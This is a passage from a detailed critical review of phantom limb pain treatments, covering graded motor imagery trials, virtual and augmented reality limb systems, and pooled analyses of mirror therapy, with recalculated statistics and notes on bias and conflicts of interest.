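Moseley argued for this order based on which parts of the brain each task uses. Judging left and right activates the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, but apparently not the primary motor cortex, which helps to carry them out. Imagining a movement activates both. If a command to move is enough to cause pain, patients should begin with the task that is furthest from commanding a movement.

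Moseley had some evidence against starting with imagined movement. In pilot work it had either had no effect or made symptoms worse, and Moseley's *Imagined movements cause pain and swelling in a patient* describes one such case. The same could happen in amputees, since Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran had noticed that trying to move a very painful phantom could increase the pain.

Moseley thought the programme might instead have worked because patients paid so much attention to a neglected limb. In the 2004 trial, they spent about 17% of the day on the exercises, or roughly two hours between eight in the morning and eight at night. If attention alone explained the benefit, the stages should work equally well in any order. Moseley (2005), in *Is successful rehabilitation of complex regional pain syndrome due to sustained attention*, tested this, again in people who had broken a wrist.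 A 2023 review by Limakatso and colleagues states that the standard order works better than a disordered one.

This is some evidence that attention isn't the whole explanation, but it comes from people who still had the limb. The three trials in amputees described below all used the standard order, so they can't show whether the order matters for phantom limb pain.

### The first trial with amputees

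In *Graded motor imagery for pathologic pain*, Moseley (2006) randomised 51 people to six weeks of graded motor imagery or to physiotherapy and ongoing medical care. Most had complex regional pain syndrome, and only nine were amputees, five in the imagery group and four in the control group.

The trial's abstract, which the International Association for the Study of Pain reprints as *Graded motor imagery for chronic pain*, gives results for the whole sample. On the 0–100 pain scale, pain fell by 23.4 points with imagery (95% confidence interval 16.2 to 30.4) and by 10.5 with physiotherapy (1.9 to 19.2), a difference of about 13 points. Moseley found no effect of diagnosis on the results, but with only nine amputees, the trial could easily have missed a large difference between the two diagnoses.

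Patients also rated how well they could do five activities they chose themselves, from 0 (unable) to 10 (normally). In the amputees' results, which Limakatso and colleagues extracted in 2023, the imagery group had an advantage of 2.4 points at the end of treatment, but at six months the two groups did not differ at all. So the abstract's statement that gains in function lasted for six months doesn't seem to hold for the amputees when the groups are compared.

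The trial scores 5 out of 10 in the Physiotherapy Evidence Database. The assessors did not know which treatment each participant had received. But Moseley did not conceal the allocation, the groups were not comparable at the start, and the analysis did not keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups.

### The Cape Town trial

Limakatso, Madden and colleagues (2020), in *The effectiveness of graded motor imagery for reducing phantom limb pain*, studied only amputees. They recruited 21 people from the physiotherapy departments of three Cape Town hospitals. All had had phantom limb pain for more than three months. Eleven had six weeks of graded motor imagery and ten had routine physiotherapy. The researchers followed them for six months.

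The patients were about 60 on average, roughly 20 years older than Moseley's amputees, and all but one had lost a leg. The imagery group did better on pain. When Limakatso and colleagues later pooled this trial with Moseley's nine amputees, the average advantage was about 21 points, with very low certainty. In this trial alone, the number needed to treat was 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 7.1. Patients in the imagery group also rated their own health about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, but the interval ran from −5 to 31, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

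The trial scores 7 out of 10 in the database, more than any other trial described so far. Its control group received physiotherapy, which is a better comparison than no treatment because those patients also saw a therapist. But the researchers did not conceal the allocation, and the patients knew which treatment they were getting. The database lists the trial as having blind assessors, whereas the 2023 review, which Limakatso also led, does not include it among the trials with a low risk of bias on this point. This disagreement matters less because the patients rated their own pain.

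The trial also seems to have been much smaller than its researchers intended. MedPath's *The effectiveness of Graded Motor Imagery on phantom limb pain and function*, a copy of the registry entry, lists a target of 46 participants. In a dissertation with nearly the same title as the article, Limakatso (2018) reports no serious adverse effects and recommends larger trials with a sham treatment.

### The GraMI trial

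The most recent trial was small and had no sham treatment. Rierola‐Fochs, Terradas‐Monllor and colleagues (2025), in *Graded Motor Imagery (GRAMI Protocol) for Phantom Limb Pain*, randomised 36 people in Catalonia, 18 to each group. Everyone had lost one limb and had pain of at least 30 on the 0–100 scale. The treatment group followed the GraMI programme at home for nine weeks. They first used a phone app to practise left/right judgements and imagined movements for 20 minutes twice a day, five days a week, and then did 20 minutes a day of mirror therapy. The full course took 25 hours, compared with five to seven hours in most of the mirror therapy trials.

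Both groups began with a half-hour lesson on phantom limb pain and the brain's ability to change, and had a phone call every week. The control group otherwise just kept taking their usual drugs. The table shows median pain on the 0–100 scale.

| | Before treatment | After nine weeks | Twelve weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraMI | 52.5 | 32.5 | 30 |
| Control | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| p-value for the difference | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

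A p-value of 0.02 means that if the treatment did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 50. The advantage fell from 17.5 points at the end of treatment to 10 points twelve weeks later. It narrowed only because the control group's pain fell, without any new treatment. The later result is also borderline, and four people had dropped out by then. The groups did not differ significantly in quality of life, everyday functioning or depression at either time.

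#### Who ran it

Sandra Rierola-Fochs, the principal investigator, enrolled the participants, assigned them to groups, taught the opening lesson and made the weekly calls. She also visited the treatment group at home before each stage to explain the exercises and deliver equipment. She helped develop GraMI, and anyone in that position would find it hard not to convey some enthusiasm.

She also assigned people to groups, which is a separate problem. She followed a list arranged in blocks of four, with equal numbers for each group. If the first two people in a block both get the treatment, the next two must be controls. Someone who can predict this might unintentionally encourage a promising patient to join now and another to wait a week. In their 2022 published plan, Rierola-Fochs and colleagues had intended to prevent this by having an outsider assign people using sealed envelopes.

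Two other researchers measured the outcomes without knowing which group each participant was in. The paper describes them as external, but one was Marc Terradas-Monllor, its second author, who also helped to analyse the data.

Participants knew which group they were in. The controls were taught why rehabilitation is important but then received none. The treatment group had three home visits, new equipment and a demanding programme that they may have expected to help. Rierola-Fochs and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a sham and the extra attention, but still conclude that GraMI is effective. The trial supports only the narrower claim that people who had the whole package reported less pain than people who did not.

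#### The sample size

The 2022 plan was for 50 participants, assuming an effect size of 0.81 (the difference between two groups divided by the usual spread of scores). For the trial itself, the team assumed a very large effect size of 1.94 and calculated that six people would be enough. They multiplied this by five recruitment centres and added 20% for dropouts, which made 36. But the team analysed all participants together, so they had no reason to multiply by the number of centres.

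The 1.94 came from a pilot trial with 20 people, *Feasibility study of a home-based graded motor imagery intervention (GraMI protocol)* (Rierola-Fochs, Terradas-Monllor and colleagues, 2025). Pain fell significantly within the treatment group, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.054). The team based its calculation on an average fall of 2.85 points out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.76. Because this fall is a change from before to after treatment, not a difference from the control group, it probably overstates the specific effect. Also, dividing 2.85 by 1.76 gives 1.62, not 1.94.

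If the original assumption of an effect size of 0.81 was right, a trial with 18 people per group would have had only about a 65% chance of finding a significant difference. Small trials that do find one tend to overestimate the effect, because a difference must be unusually large to reach significance in a small sample.

#### How the groups differed

Randomising 36 people often leaves the groups unequal, and it did here. Eleven of the 18 control patients had been in pain before their amputation, compared with six in the treatment group. Thirteen people in the treatment group were taking anticonvulsants, which are often used for nerve pain, compared with seven controls. It is hard to say which group these differences favoured.

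One row of the baseline table lists seven people in the treatment group and two controls who had lost an arm, but another row implies five in each group. The paper gives a p-value of 0.50 for the difference between seven and two. Those counts give about 0.05, so the 0.50 may be a misprint.

The main result has a similar problem. The paper's measure of the difference in pain after nine weeks is 0.08, which in a sample of 36 would correspond to a p-value of about 0.6, not 0.02. Again a misprint seems likely, because the medians differ noticeably. The paper also states that nobody's drug doses changed during the study, but later mentions that some participants reported taking less pain medication. These problems don't show that the result is wrong, but they make an independent check of the data desirable.

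### Recalculating the number needed to treat

Rierola-Fochs and colleagues counted people as responders if their pain fell by at least 20 points. After nine weeks, they report an odds ratio of 7.85 and a number needed to treat of 2.27 (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 2.51). That interval is surprisingly narrow for a trial of 36 people. The Cape Town trial, with 21 people, had an interval from 1.1 to 7.1.

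The published figures imply that 11 of 18 people responded in the treatment group and 3 of 18 in the control group. This is an inference from the two figures. A split of 15 against 7 would fit them equally well, but 11 against 3 is easier to reconcile with a control group whose median pain did not change. The calculation then goes as follows:

difference in response = 11/18 − 3/18 = 0.611 − 0.167 = 0.444

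number needed to treat = 1 ÷ 0.444 = 2.25

Rounding the difference to 0.44 gives the published 2.27. To get a standard confidence interval, one first calculates the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one trial to another:

standard error = √(0.611 × 0.389 ÷ 18 + 0.167 × 0.833 ÷ 18) = 0.145

95% interval for the difference = 0.444 ± 1.96 × 0.145 = 0.16 to 0.73

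Dividing 1 by each end of the interval gives a number needed to treat between about 1.4 and 6.2. The 15 against 7 split gives the same range. The data are therefore compatible with a treatment that helps anywhere from about one in six people who try it to most of them.

At the twelve-week follow-up, the published number needed to treat is 3.03 and the odds ratio is 4. These figures fit 12 responders against 6, again out of 18 per group, although only 16 people in each group came to that assessment. Those counts give an interval for the number needed to treat of about 1.6 to 40, but the published interval is 2.79 to 3.27. Both published intervals extend exactly 0.24 either side of their estimates, which suggests that the same mistake produced them.

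In the trial, 11 of 18 people (61%) responded to GraMI, compared with 3 of 18 controls (17%), so people in the treatment group were about 3.7 times as likely to respond. Rierola-Fochs and colleagues write that the probability of success was 7.85 times higher with GraMI, but 7.85 is the ratio of the odds. The odds of responding were 11 to 7 (1.57) with GraMI and 3 to 15 (0.2) for the controls, and 1.57 divided by 0.2 is 7.85.

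Rierola-Fochs and colleagues compare their result favourably with numbers needed to treat of 3.8 for lidocaine, 5.2 for amitriptyline and 8 for pregabalin. This comparison unfairly favours GraMI, because drug trials normally use a placebo, which largely cancels out the effects of expectation, whereas the GraMI figure includes them.

They also cite a number needed to treat of 3 (interval 1.4 to 10.1) as Moseley's 2006 result for phantom limb pain. They probably took the figures from the wrong paper, because the same ones appear in Moseley's 2004 trial, which included no amputees.

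### What each stage does alone

If the whole programme works, it would be useful to know whether patients need all of it. Left/right judgements are easy to do on a phone, and imagining movements requires no equipment. Limakatso and colleagues searched for trials in 2023 and found none that tested left/right judgements alone in amputees.

Two small trials of imagined movement gave estimates in opposite directions. In Chan and colleagues' trial, imagery did better than a covered mirror by about 16 points, with an interval that just included zero. Tung and colleagues compared nine men who imagined moving a missing leg with eleven who watched a limb move. Imagery did worse by 5.5 points, with an interval from about −6 to 17.

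These results need not contradict each other, because the trials used different comparison groups. If a covered mirror makes pain worse and watching a limb relieves it a little, imagined movement could look better than the comparison in one trial and worse in the other, even if it has no effect. Both trials are also small enough for chance to explain the results.

A larger trial from 2015 didn't test mental imagery on its own. As Aternali and Katz describe it, 27 leg amputees had two 50-minute sessions a week of muscle relaxation, mental imagery and phantom exercises, while 24 others spent the same time exercising the residual limb. The phantom exercises involved attempting movements as well as imagining them, so any benefit could have come from the relaxation or the attempted movements rather than the imagery.

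In Moseley's 2004 trial in complex regional pain syndrome, pain fell during the four weeks before patients began using the mirror. This hints that the mirror does not account for all of the pain relief, but attention and expectation may also have reduced pain in those weeks. A better test would give one group of amputees the full programme and another mirror therapy for the same number of hours, with equal staff contact.

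### A virtual reality version

In *Treating Lower Phantom Limb Pain in the Postoperative Acute Care Setting*, Roznik, Crooks and colleagues (2025) tested all three stages in a virtual reality headset with patients in a Canadian hospital who had recently lost a leg. Instead of using a mirror, patients watched a life-size virtual body move its legs while they imagined and attempted the same movements. They could move on to the next stage only if neither their pain nor their nausea had risen by more than two points out of 10.

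The study tested whether such a programme is practical so soon after surgery, and for most patients it was not. Of 52 people screened, 41 were ineligible, 17 of them because they left the hospital or moved elsewhere within three days. Five more felt too overwhelmed to take part. The other six enrolled, and four finished, after three to five sessions each.

The study had no control group and so few people that the pain scores can't show whether the treatment works. One man's phantom limb pain score rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 during his last session, although he described the feeling as fatigue. Another patient's score fell from 10 to 6 in one session and did not change in the next. Two patients could not or would not rate what they felt with a number.

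Roznik and colleagues think home use might suit more people, because patients would have more time to recover from surgery and complete the course. The headset would first have to become easier to use. Of the three patients who answered questions about using it, two needed help and saw the program freeze.

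## Virtual and augmented limbs: the systems and their trials

A computer can draw a missing limb and move it in time with the patient's intact limb, the muscles of the residual limb or the patient's brain activity. These displays are called extended reality, which includes virtual reality, where the whole scene is computer-made, and augmented reality, where the computer adds a limb to a view of the real surroundings.

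Most studies of virtual limbs have had no control group. Two randomised trials, with 75 and 81 people, are much more informative, and neither found an advantage for the more elaborate technology.

### How patients control a virtual limb

In the simplest systems, the virtual limb copies the intact one. A camera or motion sensor tracks the intact limb, the software flips the image left to right, and the display shows the result where the missing limb would be. Annapureddy, Annaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *A novel mixed reality system to manage phantom pain in-home*, tested such a system, in which leg amputees play games that call for large leg movements. This is mirror therapy with a different display, so it is no use to someone who has no intact limb to copy.

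Other systems decode signals from the residual limb. When people try to move a missing hand, muscles in the rest of the arm contract, and different attempted movements produce different patterns of electrical activity. These patterns can be distinct enough to identify the attempted hand movement even after an amputation above the elbow. Lendaro, Van der Sluis and colleagues (2024), in *Extended reality used in the treatment of phantom limb pain*, placed electrodes on the skin of the residual limb and fed the amplified signals to software that had learned which pattern went with which movement. The software then moved the virtual limb to match, so patients could see at once whether they had succeeded. Actually trying to move the missing limb is called phantom motor execution.

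Phantom motor execution requires working muscle in the residual limb but no intact limb, so in principle someone who has lost both arms could use it. But Lendaro and colleagues accepted only people who could voluntarily control part of the biceps and triceps, or of the muscles at the front and back of the thigh. They excluded people whose residual limb had too much soft tissue for the electrodes to pick up a clear signal.

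A third approach uses brain signals. In *EEG-based brain–computer interface with immersive virtual reality for phantom limb pain*, Roualdes, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) gave patients a cap with 64 electrodes that record electrical activity at the scalp. The patient imagines opening and closing the missing or paralysed hand. Software keeps only activity between 8 and 30 cycles per second, the range that typically changes when people imagine moving. Sixteen times a second, it classifies the last two seconds of activity as imagined movement of the right hand, imagined movement of the left hand, or rest. When it detects the correct imagined movement, the patient sees a virtual hand open and close.

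This method needs neither an intact limb nor any muscle in the residual limb, so it might help someone whose arm was amputated at the shoulder. But the software recognises only three mental states, so control is crude. Preparation is also slow. In the French study, each half-hour of training needed about 30 minutes of setup and another 15 of calibration.

A virtual limb can also move on its own while the patient imagines making the same movement, as in the Canadian headset programme for people who had recently lost a leg. This adds a visual display to phantom motor imagery. It needs no sensors, so people without an intact limb can use it, but their imagined movements don't control the virtual limb.

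### Headsets and screens

A headset can show the virtual limb from the patient's own viewpoint, attached to their body, while a screen shows it from outside. In Lendaro and colleagues' trial, a webcam filmed the participants, and a monitor showed them the video with a virtual arm or leg drawn over a marker. Some exercises used a fully virtual scene, also on the monitor. The trial's results may not carry over to headsets, which are more absorbing and harder to use, although people often cite it as evidence for virtual reality in general.

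PhantomAR is a headset system that leaves the real room visible and draws a virtual arm, or in one version a tentacle, onto the residual limb. The patient controls the virtual limb with the remaining muscles. Patients can walk around and handle virtual objects with both the real hand and the virtual one, which a mirror doesn't allow. Farhan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *XR SERIOUS GAMES FOR PHANTOM LIMB PAIN, NEUROFUNCTIONAL RECOVERY, AND PROSTHETIC ADOPTION*, report that PhantomAR scored 90.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, the highest score in their review. They also report a 58% fall in pain intensity, but the patients used the system only briefly and there was no comparison group. The study included healthy volunteers as well as amputees, and mainly tested the design.

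### Early studies

The study that drew most attention to virtual limbs had 14 participants and no control group. In *Phantom motor execution facilitated by machine learning and augmented reality*, Ortiz Catalan, Gudmundsdottir and Kristoffersen (2016) treated people who had lost an arm and had long-standing phantom limb pain that other treatments had failed to relieve. After 12 sessions of phantom motor execution, their Pain Rating Index had fallen by 51%, their 0–10 pain intensity by 32%, and their Weighted Pain Distribution by 47%. The last measure takes account of how much of the day a person spends at each level of pain.

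According to Farhan and colleagues' summary, pain also interfered 61% less with sleep and 43% less with everyday activities. Two of the four participants who took pain medication cut their doses, one by 81% and the other by 33%. The improvements in pain intensity and Weighted Pain Distribution remained six months later.

These results are encouraging for people who had already tried other treatments, but there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from controlling the limb. Lendaro and colleagues point out that clinics around the world nevertheless began using the treatment before anyone had tested it in a randomised trial. They also cite a 2018 trial in which Perry and colleagues tested another system for arm amputees, the Virtual Integration Environment, as part of the evidence that moving, imagining or watching a phantom limb can reduce pain.

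Headset studies have mostly been smaller still. In those Farhan and colleagues describe, pain often fell steeply during a session. One patient's pain fell by 90% on a scale of drawn faces, and the relief lasted about a day. In a report on two leg amputees, five of six pain scores taken after sessions were zero. Distraction could easily explain such relief, and few of the researchers checked how long it lasted. In another pilot study, the changes were not significant or did not last.

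A Japanese study of one man shows why it is hard to learn much from individual cases. Yoshimura and colleagues alternated periods with and without virtual reality, starting without it. His score on a 220-point pain questionnaire was 147 in the first period without virtual reality and 128 in the first period with it. The score then dropped to 93 when the treatment stopped and rose slightly to 100 when the treatment resumed. The benefit may have taken time to appear and then outlasted the treatment. But his pain might equally have been improving for other reasons, since it fell most while he was not being treated.

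Home use has had mixed results. Annaswamy, Bahirat and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical feasibility and preliminary outcomes of a novel mixed reality system*, lent seven people an early version of the leg-copying system for a month. Only four finished, and their pain scores showed no clear trend. In the later study by Annapureddy and colleagues, 11 people used the system, and average current pain fell from 1.75 to 1.125 on a five-point scale. In a third study, four amputees had a muscle-controlled system at home for a year. They were supposed to do eight sessions a month but did anywhere from none to 11, and one person had given up by the seventh month.

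### Mirror therapy followed by augmented reality

Rothgangel, Braun and colleagues (*Traditional and augmented reality mirror therapy*, 2018) tested augmented reality as a way for patients to continue treatment at home after a course of mirror therapy. The 75 participants had each lost one leg, on average about three years earlier, and had average pain of at least 3 out of 10. Vascular disease was the most common cause of amputation, followed by injury.

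For the first four weeks, 51 people had mirror therapy and the other 24 exercised the intact leg without a mirror. Each group was to have at least ten half-hour sessions. For the next six weeks, 26 people from the mirror therapy group used an augmented reality programme at home, while the other 25 continued with an ordinary mirror. The exercise group continued exercising without supervision.

At four weeks, pain intensity had fallen by an average of 26.3% with mirror therapy and 6.9% with exercise, according to *COVID‐19*, an article on remote care for people who have lost limbs. The difference was not statistically significant, but Rothgangel and colleagues thought that some subgroups might still have benefited.

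The augmented reality programme did no better. In their table of results, Aternali and Katz list no significant difference between the groups at either four or ten weeks. At six months, the only significant difference was in how long the pain lasted, and it favoured the people who had continued with an ordinary mirror. Even this may be a chance finding. The team measured the frequency, duration and intensity of pain at three times, which makes at least nine comparisons. If the treatments were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

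1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37.

The same people supplied all the scores, so the comparisons were not independent, but the calculation shows how easily one of them could reach significance.

The article on remote care instead states that the augmented reality programme helped more than exercise. This conflicts with Aternali and Katz's account, which is more detailed and therefore probably more reliable. The article may have mistaken a larger average improvement for a significant one. It also reports that the researchers blamed the programme's disappointing results on patients not feeling that the virtual limb was theirs.

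#### How much treatment patients received

Many participants did not get the treatment as planned. *Feasibility of a traditional and teletreatment approach to mirror therapy*, a companion paper, reports that only 16 of the 51 people in mirror therapy (31%) received it as the trial's guidelines specified. Fourteen people (56%) used the augmented reality programme enough. These figures reflect different standards, since the first depends on how therapists delivered a course of treatment and the second on how much patients used a programme at home. The article on remote care nevertheless takes them to mean that patients found the programme more engaging than the mirror.

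Poor delivery could have hidden a real benefit. When designing the programme, the researchers argued in *Design and Development of a Telerehabilitation Platform* that lasting relief probably requires at least one session a day for weeks or months. The trial therefore gives a fair idea of what to expect when ordinary clinics offer these treatments, but it is a weaker test of what they could achieve if everyone followed the plan.

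Otherwise the methods were good. The trial scores 8 out of 10 in the Physiotherapy Evidence Database, one point more than the Cape Town trial of graded motor imagery. The researchers concealed the allocation, and the people who collected the scores did not know who had received which treatment. The trial lost points only because the patients and therapists knew. Aternali and Katz still judge its risk of bias to be high. The two ratings are compatible because the database score is a count of good features, while a single serious weakness, such as unblinded patients, can bias a result.

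### Trying to move the limb or imagining it

Lendaro and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of phantom motor execution. They expected execution to relieve more pain than phantom motor imagery, because one theory holds that relief depends on how fully a treatment engages the brain's movement and touch circuits. Ortiz-Catalan, who led the 2016 study and was the senior researcher on this trial, had proposed the theory.

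The team screened 145 people and randomised 81 of them at nine clinics in seven countries, assigning about twice as many to execution as to imagery. They lost one participant's data, which left 52 people in the execution group and 28 in the imagery group. The average participant was 58 and had lost a limb nearly 12 years earlier. About three-quarters had lost a leg.

Participants were scheduled for 15 two-hour sessions, once, twice or five times a week. Both groups used the same equipment to practise movements with the virtual limb, try to match target postures and play games. In the execution group, participants controlled the limb with their muscles. In the imagery group, the limb moved by itself and participants imagined moving with it. They also wore electrodes, and a warning appeared on the screen if these detected muscle contractions.

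This comparison was much fairer than those in most mirror therapy trials, because both groups received the same amount of attention and used equally impressive technology. Participants did not know that the trial had a second treatment, and the two groups reported expecting similar benefit and finding their treatment similarly credible. The therapists knew which treatment they were giving, but other staff collected the scores once treatment had begun.

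#### The main result

The main outcome was the change in the Pain Rating Index between the start and the last session. It fell by 9.35 points (64.5%) with execution and 10.03 points (68.2%) with imagery. There was no sign that execution was better (p = 0.75 for the difference). The index fell by more than half in 71% of the execution group and 68% of the imagery group.

The paper does not give a confidence interval for the difference, but the published figures allow an estimate. The changes had a standard deviation of 10.67 points in the execution group and 8.39 in the imagery group, so

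standard error = √(10.67² ÷ 52 + 8.39² ÷ 28) = 2.17

95% interval for the difference = −0.68 ± 1.96 × 2.17 = −4.9 to 3.6

A negative number favours imagery. The researchers had designed the trial to detect an advantage of 4 points for execution, and the interval just about rules out an advantage that large. Either treatment could still be better by 2 or 3 points, so the trial doesn't show that they are equally good.

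The true interval is slightly wider, because some of the scores are estimates. Six people withdrew before their first session and others left later. The percentages in the paper imply that 63 people supplied scores at the last session and 56 at six months. The researchers filled in the missing scores with a statistical model. They also tried a more cautious method, which assumes that people who left stayed at their last recorded score. With that method, the index fell by 55% with execution and 43% with imagery. The difference between the groups was still not significant, but the headline figure of 68% for imagery depends on how the missing scores are estimated.

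#### Six months later

The three pain measures differed greatly in how long they showed a benefit. The table shows how far each had fallen from its starting value.

| Measure | Group | Last session | One month later | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain Rating Index | Execution | 64.5% | 45.5% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| Pain Rating Index | Imagery | 68.2% | 53.4% | 41.8% | 45.4% |
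| 0–10 pain intensity | Execution | 44.0% | 18.0% | 21.8% | 9.8% |
| 0–10 pain intensity | Imagery | 31.1% | 4.6% | 2.9% | rose 3.1% |
| Weighted Pain Distribution | Execution | 23.2% | 11.1% | 11.7% | 5.9% |
| Weighted Pain Distribution | Imagery | 38.6% | 34.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |

On the 0–100 pain scale, average intensity in the execution group started at about 45. It was 20 points lower at the last session, but only 4 points below its starting level six months later. In the imagery group it started at about 40, fell by 12 or 13 points, and ended about a point higher than it began. Much of the relief appears to have lasted on the Pain Rating Index, but hardly any on the other two measures. The paper's text makes this difference harder to see by quoting some of the intensity figures as if they were results for the index.

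One possible explanation is that the pain became less distressing without becoming much less intense, which would still be worth having. Four of the 15 descriptors in the index concern distress more than sensation: tiring-exhausting, sickening, fearful and punishing-cruel. Adding up the published percentages shows that participants used these four about half as often at six months as at the start, and the 11 sensory words about 29% less often, though some, such as "tender", were as common as before. Mood and catastrophic thinking about pain also improved. But the percentages leave out people who dropped out, who may have been doing worse. Participants had also answered the same questions at every session, and might have chosen fewer words as the list became familiar.

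#### What the missing control group would have shown

The trial had no untreated or sham group, so it can't show that either treatment works. Executing and imagining phantom movements might both relieve pain, or the relief might come from watching the virtual limb, which both groups did. It might also come from attention, expectation or the passing of time.

Regression to the mean is probably a smaller problem here than in many trials. Participants needed only a Pain Rating Index above zero to qualify, so the team did not select for high scores that day. Some may still have volunteered because their pain was unusually bad.

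Expectation is a bigger concern, because the researchers told participants that earlier studies had proven their treatment effective. Telling both groups this made the comparison fairer, but it probably also increased the improvement both reported. By the end, participants had spent about 30 hours with a therapist, and some may have been reluctant to say the treatment had failed. Lendaro and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that they blinded the assessors, but the patients rated their own pain.

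They argue that placebo effects were probably minor because patients given placebos in drug trials for phantom limb pain typically improve by only about 20%. But those patients know they might be taking an inactive pill, and they don't usually spend 30 hours with a therapist. The researchers also cite the lasting improvement as evidence against a placebo effect, but this is less convincing because little of the fall in intensity lasted.

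A therapist collected the first pain scores at a visit without any treatment. During treatment, an evaluator collected them at the end of each two-hour session, when participants had just spent a long time concentrating on something other than their pain. The fall from the first score to the last could therefore include relief that wore off the same evening. In the execution group, the reduction in pain intensity shrank from 44% at the last session to 18% a month later, but some of this change may be a real effect fading once treatment stopped. Diaries kept on days without a session could have separated such an effect from relief that lasted only a few hours.

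None of these problems favours either group, so they do not invalidate the main comparison. But they undermine the paper's further conclusion that both treatments are "viable treatment options" and alternatives to drugs.

In one secondary result, imagery appeared to reduce interference with sleep more than execution did. But the imagery group began with much worse interference, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 4.1, so it had more room to improve.

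The results also apply only to people who can tolerate the exercises. The team excluded anyone whose phantom limb pain got much worse when they moved the phantom or imagined moving it, and anyone whose residual limb hurt a lot when its muscles contracted. Moseley designed graded motor imagery for patients with this kind of difficulty. No one in the trial reported adverse effects, but the people most likely to have them had been excluded.

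#### One participant's later treatment

In *Regaining the intention to live after relief of intractable phantom limb pain*, Munoz-Novoa, van Veldhoven and colleagues describe a man in the imagery group who had begun the formal process for euthanasia in the Netherlands because of his pain. The pain disappeared during the trial, returned within a month, and disappeared again when he trained at home, after which he gave up the plan. The researchers had taken him out of the trial's follow-up to let him resume training, so its later results do not include his actual scores. A single case without a comparison cannot show that the training relieved his pain.

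#### Commercial interests

Four of the researchers had links to Integrum, a Swedish company. Munoz-Novoa and Iqbal worked for it during the trial. Ortiz-Catalan and Kristoffersen consulted for it, though the paper does not specify whether they were paid. Ortiz-Catalan and Iqbal own shares in the company. Ortiz-Catalan is the inventor on a patent related to the technology but does not own the patent. Three of the four also worked on the case study.

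The main result went against the treatment Ortiz-Catalan had developed, and the team published it plainly, which is a good reason to trust the comparison. The team's interests matter more for the claim that both treatments work. That claim also favours the technology, since both groups used the same equipment. It depends on improvements that the trial could not attribute to the treatments because it had no control group.

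If imagery is as good as execution, patients may not need most of the equipment. The man in the case study trained at home without electrodes, using software on his own computer. Lendaro and colleagues ask whether imagery would work as well with simpler equipment. A trial could test this by comparing people who imagine movements while watching a virtual limb with people who imagine the same movements without one.

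### Control by brain signals

Roualdes and colleagues recruited seven patients at a hospital in Nantes to test their brain-controlled hand. One withdrew, and another's pain scores were too erratic to analyse. Of the remaining five, one was an amputee. The other four had damage to the brachial plexus, the network of nerves that connects the neck to the arm. They still had the arm but had lost some or all of its movement or feeling. Their pain may have similar causes to an amputee's, but the study has usable data on phantom limb pain in the strict sense from only one person.

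The patients had up to ten sessions in two weeks, wearing a headset that showed them a complete virtual body. A sensor tracked the good arm so that its virtual copy moved normally, while brain signals controlled the other virtual hand. Patients usually succeeded in more than 70% of the exercises, even as the exercises became harder. However, they could join the study only if the software had recognised their imagined movements at least 70% of the time in an earlier test, so these success rates may not apply to patients in general.

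The patients recorded their pain every day for a month before and a month after the first session, which is better than asking about pain immediately after treatment. The researchers measured sudden attacks of pain by multiplying the intensity of each attack by its duration and adding up the results. By the fourth week, the typical daily total had fallen by 30% to 92%, depending on the patient. Continuous pain changed much less, by an average of less than one point out of 10.

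One patient's attacks became worse before they improved, and in the second week of training his typical daily total was about six times what it had been at the start. The amputee's attacks fell by 46% by the fourth week, while her continuous pain stayed at 2 out of 10. Her continuous pain was 4.5 at the later follow-up, but patients were by then recording their pain weekly, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

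For the group as a whole, pain had largely returned to its original level after three to six months. With five patients and no control group, the study can show that the system is usable but not that it caused the temporary relief. A useful next step would be to give some patients a virtual hand that opens and closes independently of their brain signals. If they improved as much as patients who controlled the hand, the brain control would be unnecessary.

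### A review without the randomised trials

Farhan and colleagues searched four databases up to January 2026 for studies of extended-reality games for amputees. They found 24, ten of which measured phantom limb pain. Pain fell in all ten, but none had a comparison group, and the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence very low. They also thought studies with disappointing results had probably gone unpublished.

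The review states that no randomised trial contributed evidence on pain. It omits the trials by Rothgangel and colleagues and by Lendaro and colleagues, although both had appeared before the search. Rothgangel and colleagues' trial may not have met the reviewers' definition of a game. The reason for omitting Lendaro and colleagues' trial is less clear, because its participants did play games and the review included the 2016 study of the same treatment.

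This omission affects their conclusions. They compared separate uncontrolled studies, which differed in their patients, pain scales and length of treatment, and concluded that phantom motor execution in augmented reality produced the largest and longest-lasting relief. From this they infer that how a treatment works matters more than how immersive it is. But in the one trial that randomised people to execution or imagery, execution had no advantage.

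The review's figures for the largest effects are also hard to verify. It cites two studies for them, but neither tested phantom motor execution in augmented reality. One tested balance training in leg amputees, and the other was Yoshimura and colleagues' study of one man using virtual reality. The citations as published do not support the figures, though the reference numbers may be wrong.

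## What the pooled results show, and how far to trust them

A meta-analysis averages the results of several trials, giving the most weight to the most precise. This is useful when trials are small, as nearly all trials of these treatments are, because chance errors in different directions partly cancel out. Averaging does not cancel errors in the same direction, so if patients in every trial report less pain because they know they are getting the new treatment, the average will overstate the benefit too.

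Reviewers have pooled the mirror therapy trials several times, with results ranging from a large benefit to no detectable benefit. There is much less data to pool for graded motor imagery in amputees, and hardly any for extended reality.

### Five reviews of mirror therapy

The most favourable result comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of mirror therapy on phantom limb sensation and phantom limb pain*. They found 11 randomised trials and pooled nine. The trials did not all measure pain in the same way, so Wang and colleagues used the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores. It was −0.81, which they describe as a large effect. They call the quality of the evidence "fair", which is not one of GRADE's four ratings but may mean moderate.

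Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Mirror Therapy for Phantom Limb Pain*, pooled ten trials, with 450 people by Leal and colleagues' count. They found a smaller benefit within the first month, −0.46, and no evidence of a long-term effect, though few trials had tested for one. They also report that people who had been in pain for more than a year benefited more, but the estimate for that group was the same as for everyone together, −0.46.

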